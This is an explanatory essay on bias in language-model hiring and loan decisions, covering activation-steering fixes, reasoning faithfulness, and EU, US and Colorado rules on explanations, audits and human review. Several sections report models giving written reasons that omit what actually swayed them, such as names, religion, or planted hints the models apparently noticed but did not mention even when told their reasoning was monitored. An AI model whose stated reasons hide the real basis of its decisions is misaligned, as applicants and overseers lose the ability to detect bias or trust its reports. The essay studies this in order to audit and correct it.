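The most detailed study of hiring is Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They took 111 real IT résumés and made copies that differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled that the candidate was a Black or white man or woman. They then asked each model whether to interview the candidate. The models included three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones, whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

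Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of principles. These instructions seemed to work in a simple test, where the open models' racial gaps in interview rates were no more than about 2 percentage points.

The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only yes or no. The largest gap in the study was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description included passages about diversity, but removing them made little difference.

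Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap when the prompt included Meta's details. The gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Written reasoning can therefore improve decisions, but employers can't rely on it to do so.

The reasoning also didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a mode that produces longer reasoning, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision, without any acknowledgement of this in the reasoning.

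In one of these pairs, "Tamika Williams" got an interview and "Todd Baker" didn't. They had the same résumé, which described about 20 years of technical work, mostly in the military. Both explanations included the military background and the unpolished format as concerns, but the experience outweighed them only in the explanation for Williams. A manager who read only one of the explanations would have no reason to object.

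The researchers added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Even without names, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

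### Correcting the model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing what happens inside the model. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers. The correction for race works as follows at each layer:

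1. Run the model on short artificial texts about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and find the midpoint b.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, shift each activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint.

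In symbols, where v·u measures how far v lies along u:

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

If the two averages lie at 5 and 1, the midpoint is 3. An activation at 5 moves down by 2 and one at 1 moves up by 2, so their positions along u no longer distinguish the groups. Components at right angles to u don't change. The full method subtracts a similar correction for gender at the same time.

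In the four open models, this reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all. It also reduced the bias from college names, although the artificial texts had nothing to do with colleges. This second reduction is the best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

The table shows two measures of possible downsides. The first is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The second is the share of all candidates who got an interview in the realistic setting.

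| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviews before | Interviews after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General ability hardly fell except in the smallest model. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. With two groups of equal size, raising the lower rate to match the higher one increases the overall rate by half the gap, so even a 12-point gap would account for only 6 points. The correction probably also made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would need to check again how strictly it screens candidates.

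These results support explaining a model's decisions by examining its internals instead of its stated reasons. Claude's written reasons for rejecting Baker did not indicate that his name and pronouns mattered, and only the comparison with Williams showed that they did. In the open models, the researchers could also change the internal representations of race and gender. Doing so shrank the gaps in interview rates, which is evidence that those representations had influenced the decisions.

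This approach requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers could not use it on the commercial models. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually can't either. Someone also has to decide which characteristics to correct, and this study covered only two races and two genders. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods of reducing a chosen bias, some of which also edit internal activations, on ten models and found that reducing one bias could make others worse. A bank that corrected for race would therefore still have to test for bias by age and religion.

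### Does asking for a rationale make decisions fairer?

Asking a model for written reasons might make it more careful, even if the reasons don't reveal a bias. Two studies posted in 2026 tested this by comparing prompts with and without a request for reasons.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. A candidate might speak Tamil or volunteer at a mosque. The language models they tested could identify the suggested ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Languages revealed the most about ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender.

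The researchers tested 18 models in two ways. In the first, the model chose between a variant and the original résumé, which had no such details. In the second, it scored each résumé separately, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. Candidates with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally did best, and those with Malay or Indian markers did worst. The table shows the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, in percentage points.

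| Test | No rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two résumés | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Share of jobs with a top score | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Tan and colleagues suggest that asking for explanations may amplify bias. The evidence is weak, because the average increases are small, some models improved while others got worse, and no test for a consistent direction was statistically significant. Their more cautious conclusion, that asking for explanations does not reliably reduce bias, is well supported.

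The other study, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), comes from a 2024 thesis and tested older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. The researchers asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less money, which an employer who checked only hiring decisions would have missed.

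Asking for reasons did not consistently reduce the bias, but it did reduce hiring by 15% to 40%, depending on the prompt and how the researchers signalled gender. The researchers measured bias with p-values, which is a weakness because p-values depend on the number of cases as well as the size of the gap. The study is therefore better evidence that explanations changed the models' decisions than that they left the amount of bias unchanged.

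The direction of bias also varies between studies. Singapore's minorities did worse in one study, while Black candidates did better in Karvonen and Marks's tests. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording in a job advert led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit had the opposite effect. An auditor therefore can't assume which group a model will disadvantage.

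### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

Most of these tests look only for biases that researchers already suspect. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. One language model reads a sample of applications and proposes details that might affect the decision. It then writes matched versions with each detail strengthened or removed, and the researchers compare the tested model's decisions on them. They count a detail as a hidden bias if it has a statistically significant effect and the tested model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changes.

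They applied this to seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. The table gives examples from the 2,500 artificial loan applications.

| Detail in the application | Model | Change in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is a woman | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.8 |
| Applicant has good English | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 |
| Application has a formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 |
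| Applicant belongs to an ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 |
| Applicant belongs to a minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.7 |

In one pair of applications, a single sentence about religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one response but said in the other that good credit outweighed the same debts. Religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses in which it had changed the decision.

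Few auditors would have thought to test for a formal tone. English proficiency could act as a proxy for national origin. But a hidden factor isn't always unfair, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to whoever uses the method. The method can also miss biases. When the researchers instructed a model to follow a bias secretly, the method caught it 85% of the time.

Telling a model to disclose its influences can make it report ones that don't exist. In December 2025, Mehta tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, by planting hints at wrong answers in exam questions. The models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of cases, and telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to report any hints raised the figure to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of cases where there was none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9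 percentage points.

Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so the count may include responses that said there was no hint. The 20.7% also includes cases where the hint had no effect on the answer, and the models did nothing wrong by leaving it out of those. When asked afterwards, the models almost always said they had noticed the hint, and Mehta concludes that they had chosen not to report it. But the follow-up question asked about hints, which could have prompted the models to find them in the earlier text.

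Newer models may have less bias for their stated reasons to reveal. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their names sounded Black or white. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

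The models in this study gave one-word answers with their reasoning switched off, so the researchers had no stated reasons to examine and found the biases from outcomes alone. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is encouraging, but each model saw only basic facts about the job, much as in the simple test where Karvonen and Marks's models also looked fair. The result doesn't show how GPT-5.4-mini would behave with a real company's instructions.

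Tests with matched candidates also can't show how a model treats real applicants, whose qualifications differ. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested nine general language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. They hid the names and told the models to reason step by step and ignore protected attributes. For eight of the nine models, the lowest selection rate among racial groups was less than four-fifths of the highest. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing product that did better in the test, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

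### When written reasons do expose a bias

Defenders of written reasoning argue that leaving something out is different from misrepresenting it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a few sentences can't describe everything that happens inside a model, so an explanation can omit a hint and still describe steps that affected the answer. To test this, they deleted the reasoning, or trained the model to forget individual steps, and checked whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

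They also had models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. Repetition hardly helped when the hint was a hidden label or a pattern of symbols. An auditor could use the same technique on a suspicious loan refusal, but bias from an applicant's name may be more like the hidden label than the professor's opinion, and so hard to detect this way.

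Models sometimes state an improper reason openly. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked six models to continue stories, such as one about a Muslim man entering a shop with a backpack. In 34.2% of the cases that ended in a stereotype, the reasoning appealed to supposed statistics about the group. *BiasTrace* (2026) lists warning signs, such as unsupported assumptions about a group, so that a second model can screen reasoning for them.

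How often a model makes explicitly biased statements may depend on how familiar the test is. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) examined more than 27,000 pieces of reasoning from five models on four tests of gender bias. Such statements appeared only on the newest test, which came out after the models were trained. The researchers suspect that the models had learned from the older tests what a good answer looks like. If so, the absence of biased statements on a well-known test is weak evidence of how a model will reason about a real applicant.

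A model can also mention a characteristic without using it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic details far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". To check whether that was true, the bank would have to change the detail and run the application again. An open appeal to group statistics is good evidence of an improper reason, but a passing mention is only a reason to test further, and not mentioning a characteristic is no evidence that the model was fair.

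### Agents whose decisions nobody reviews

An AI agent can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. A bank might use one to sort applications, request documents, refuse the weakest cases and write the refusal letters. The bank could keep all of the agent's reasoning, but no one would have time to read most of it. A reviewer who did read a file would see a sensible account of that applicant's debts, and people often follow biased advice even when it comes without a persuasive reason.

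Small biases matter more at this scale. The 3.7-percentage-point effect of religion would change the outcome for a net 370 of every 10,000 applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that such effects can also compound when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Suppose an agent screens applicants in four stages, and each stage passes 50% of the remaining applicants from one group and 47% from another. The ratio of pass rates at each stage is 0.94, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. After all four stages, 6.25% of the first group and 4.88% of the second remain, a ratio of 0.78, which is below the threshold.

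The bank can have another model scan all the reasoning for openly improper grounds, which is inexpensive and will catch some cases. It also needs to compare the groups' results at each stage and at the end. For a random sample of files, it can change the name, college or religion and rerun the whole process in a copy of the system that sends no letters. If the decision changes more often in one group's favour than the other's, the bank has found a bias, regardless of the reasons the agent gave.

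## What the law asks of explanations, bias tests and human review

A bank can compare groups' results and rerun sample files voluntarily. Legal requirements vary by country and industry, but most use one of three safeguards: reasons for the affected person, tests of outcomes, or review by a human. Each addresses a different problem. An applicant who is given reasons can discover that the bank recorded her income incorrectly. A test can show that one group does worse than another. A reviewer can consider a fact that was missing from the model's data.

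### What a refused applicant can find out

Suppose an applicant misses the bank's pass mark by 8 points. Compared with the average applicant, she lost 30 points for her debts, 25 for a short time in her job, 20 for her income, 15 for a missed payment and 12 for her postcode.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a person who is refused credit to specific reasons. The lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and must either state its principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the pass mark. But according to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The letter could therefore read "existing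 debts, length of employment, income, payment history".

That letter leaves out her postcode, although she would have got the loan without the 12 points deducted for it. Each of the other four deductions was also large enough to decide the result. A list of the largest factors can therefore omit one that decided the outcome.

The lender also has some choice about which factors count as the largest. Under the commentary, it can compare her with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed. Suppose she scores 20 points for income and 10 for debts. If all applicants average 45 and 25, her biggest shortfall is income, but if those who just passed average 25 and 30, it is debts. Either letter would be accurate, much as two versions of SHAP can explain one score differently and both be correct.

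When a decision is made solely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand.

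The Court suggested that a company could explain a decision by saying how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

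Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can apply when a loan officer signs the refusal. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

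Other EU law often protects people who apply for personal loans. Whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets the borrower ask for an explanation, put her own case and request a review. Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026.

The table shows what the bank might tell the same applicant under each law. The wording is illustrative.

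| Law | What she might learn |
|---|---|
| US credit law | "Existing debts, length of employment, income, payment history" |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Which of her data the bank scored and how, and "With €4,000 less debt, you would have passed" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "A model scored your application. An officer refused it because the score was too low, mainly because of your debts" |

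### Could one person's reasons reveal a pattern?

She could not learn from any of these answers whether the bank treats her group worse. Even if the US letter listed her postcode, she would need to know who lives there and how other applicants fared. A single explanation can prove bias only in unusual cases, such as when it gives a protected attribute as a reason.

Many refusal letters together can reveal more than a single letter. Suppose a bank cites postcode in its letters to 10% of the refused applicants in group A and 40% of those in group B. A consumer organisation with 50 letters from each group would expect about five from group A and 20 from group B to cite postcode, a difference too large to put down to chance.

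This is a kind of outcome test that uses explanations as data. As with other such tests, the organisation must know each person's group, and people who volunteer their letters may not be typical. The organisation also couldn't calculate approval rates, because successful applicants don't get refusal letters. If postcode usually ranked fifth, the pattern wouldn't appear in letters that list only four reasons.

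### Grounds to contest and a way to change the result

Reasons help the applicant even when the bank's decisions are not biased. If the letter cites a payment she never missed, she can dispute the record. If it cites a gap in employment, she can explain that she was on parental leave. For many fully automated decisions, GDPR Article 22 gives her the right to state her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

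She may also want to know what to do before applying again, which researchers call recourse. It requires a narrower search than an ordinary counterfactual:

minimise cost(a), subject to score(x + a) ≥ pass mark

Here x is her current situation and a is a set of changes she can make. An explanation such as "If you lived elsewhere, you would have passed" may be true but useless to her.

An applicant needs different information for contesting a decision than for recourse. The US letter helps her look for a mistake, but doesn't state how much debt to repay. "With €4,000 less debt, you would have passed" gives her that amount, but she couldn't learn from it that the bank has recorded a missed payment in her file by someone else with the same name. A useful explanation would list both the facts the bank used and a change that would help.

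Even an accurate target can mislead her. Suppose each €1,000 of debt lowers her score by 2 points, so repaying €4,000 would gain the 8 points she needs. If the model also adds 1 point for each €1,000 of savings, and she repays the debt from savings, her net gain is only 4 points, and she would have to repay €8,000 to gain all 8. The bank might also retrain its model or raise its pass mark before she returns, and none of the rights above requires it to honour the target it gave her.

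### Bias tests in New York and the EU

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires outcome testing. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool.

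The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The calculation can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed. For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 52% of one group and 48% of another do so, the ratio is 0.92. But an employer that interviews only the top 10% might select 14% of one group and 6% of the other, a ratio of 0.43.

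Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

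Official enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

A bank can't compare ethnic groups if it isn't allowed to use data on ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The AI Act originally let only providers, the companies that develop AI systems, use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that rule with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other AI systems.

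To use sensitive data to correct bias, the bank must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit who can see the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These rules protect applicants' privacy, but they could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor or to monitor approvals for years.

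Article 4a allows deployers to look for bias but does not require them to. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to do so, although the Act sets no maximum gap between groups. A European bank, as a deployer, can therefore choose whether to calculate a ratio, whereas a New York employer must calculate one but may not have to act on the result.

### When a signature counts as a human decision

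GDPR Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Because the right applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could try to avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal and saying that a person decided.

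The EU Court of Justice limited this option in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a lender an applicant's credit score, and the lender refused her a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bureau wouldn't owe her one and the lender wouldn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

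Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the *SCHUFA* judgment broadly, so that a decision can count as automated even if an officer has real authority to depart from the score, as long as the score decisively shapes the result. They conclude that a bank could meet all the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. This fits the evidence that people often follow advice they are free to reject. But in *SCHUFA* the scorer and the lender were separate companies, and the Court did not quantify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank that scores its own applicants could argue that its officers' overrides show real human judgement.

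The AI Act's oversight rules apply before anything goes wrong. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. A loan officer's employer therefore receives instructions for use, but the article gives the loan applicant nothing directly. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

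### Can anyone enforce a duty to be aware of automation bias?

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias and argue that it will be hard to apply.

One difficulty is that the duty falls on the provider, which may be the wrong party, or only one of the right ones. The provider controls the officer's screen and the instructions that come with it, but the bank controls his workload, his training and how his manager reacts when he overrides a score. Laux and Ruschemeier think the bank's duties under Article 26 should also cover automation bias, but the article doesn't mention it.

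Blind acceptance is even harder to prove, because a single refusal that matches the model's advice could also come from careful agreement. A court would usually need a series of decisions, or experts who could examine records such as how long the officer spent on each file. To call the officer's acceptance a mistake, the court would also need to know what he should have decided, which is often unknown.

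Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring system whose provider treats a selection ratio below 0.8 as unfair. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women, a ratio of 0.75. The overseer sees that the system has failed the provider's test but may still judge the process fair. EU discrimination law has no fixed threshold to settle the matter, because courts have relied more on context than on statistics. If the overseer accepts the selection, there is no agreed right answer that would show whether he simply deferred to the system.

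This argument is strong against proving automation bias in one disputed decision, but weaker against testing a bank's oversight as a whole. The bank could plant obvious errors in a sample of practice files, such as an income with a missing zero, and count how many its officers catch. It could also give different officers the same file with opposite recommendations and see how far their decisions follow the advice, which doesn't require knowing the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that such testing might be the best standard, but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist.

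They also warn that the Act could lead to overcorrection. It mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a provider may find it safer to encourage officers to reject advice, even when the advice is right. Some of the harm would fall on applicants. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected much of the advice they received, which suggests that overcorrection is a real possibility.

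### The case that oversight serves fairness

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that human oversight could make decisions fairer in three ways: people can correct a system's bias, be answerable for its decisions, and respond to individual circumstances with empathy. In their example of empathy, a teacher learns that a student with poor marks has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home. A rigid standard would penalise the student, but the teacher can offer more time or another form of assessment.

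The argument from individual circumstances is the most persuasive, because a person can gather information that is missing from a model's fixed set of inputs. For example, an officer can phone an applicant and learn why she left her job. The claim that people correct bias has less support, since people in several experiments adopted a model's bias or added their own. Empathy can also be unequal if an officer listens more patiently to people like himself.

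A named overseer gives the applicant someone to hold accountable, but it would be unfair to blame an officer who has three minutes per file. Corrêa and colleagues recognise several such problems and conclude that the Act only partly supports their aims, because of how it divides duties between providers and deployers, because it says little about organisational oversight, and because explanations may encourage over-reliance.

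### What job applicants want from a procedure

People may value an explanation or an appeal because it can reverse a mistake, or because it treats them with respect whatever the result. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tried to separate these motives. It asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to make eight choices, each between two hypothetical hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, which safeguards they offered, and whether they wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

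The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system. The human roles are compared with an AI that decides alone.

| Feature | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides | 28.7 |
| AI screens first, human decides among the rest | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
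| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |

People valued an appeal about equally at the lowest and highest error rates, and the results rule out a difference of more than 3 points. If they wanted an appeal only to correct errors, it should have mattered more to them at the 30% error rate, where three times as many qualified applicants need one. The values of the explanation, the audit and the option of a human evaluation also held steady, within 5 points.

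The value people placed on having a human decide didn't rise with the error rate either. It was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. People slightly preferred a human who received suggestions from the AI to one who saw only the candidates it had passed. This preference didn't grow with the error rate, even though only the first human could select someone the AI would reject.

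These results count against the idea that people value procedure only for correcting errors. They don't establish that people value it for the respect it shows, because participants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing took no time or effort. Every system made some errors, so there was always something to correct.

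The low value applicants place on the audit is not a reason to drop it. Wang and colleagues point out that individual applicants can't use an audit. A rejected candidate can't cite one to get her case reopened, but an appeal would not show that the system rejects women more often than men. Applicants' preferences are good evidence of what they want for themselves, but not of which safeguard finds discrimination.

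### What applies in December 2026

Amendments to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the areas affected.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Apply now |
| US duty to give reasons for refusing credit | Applies now |
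| New York City's Local Law 144 | Applies now |
| AI Act Article 4a, on sensitive data | Applies now |
| AI Act Articles 10, 13, 14 and 26, for credit and hiring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Not postponed by name, but depends on the high-risk rules |
| Colorado's new AI law | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, whose general start date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant refused a loan today would probably do better to rely on the GDPR or consumer credit law.

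Under the text the European Union adopted, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 could keep it outside these rules for as long as it makes no significant changes to the design.

The July amendments did not change the GDPR, but the European Commission had separately proposed changes to it in November 2025. The proposal would reword Article 22 to make clear that a company can fully automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would also let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect an applicant who wants her file so she can dispute a rejection.

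Colorado has shifted its AI law from preventing discrimination towards individual rights. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive US state AI law, would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops this duty.

The replacement covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions, including lending and hiring. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a person who gets an adverse decision must receive a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days. She can also correct false personal data and request "meaningful human review". This description may tell her less than the US credit letter, which has to give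 reasons for the refusal.

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the organisations likely to use such technology and that individuals can't sue under it, though they can still sue under existing discrimination law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation. The start date could be delayed, because a legal challenge by the AI company xAI was still pending in May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).
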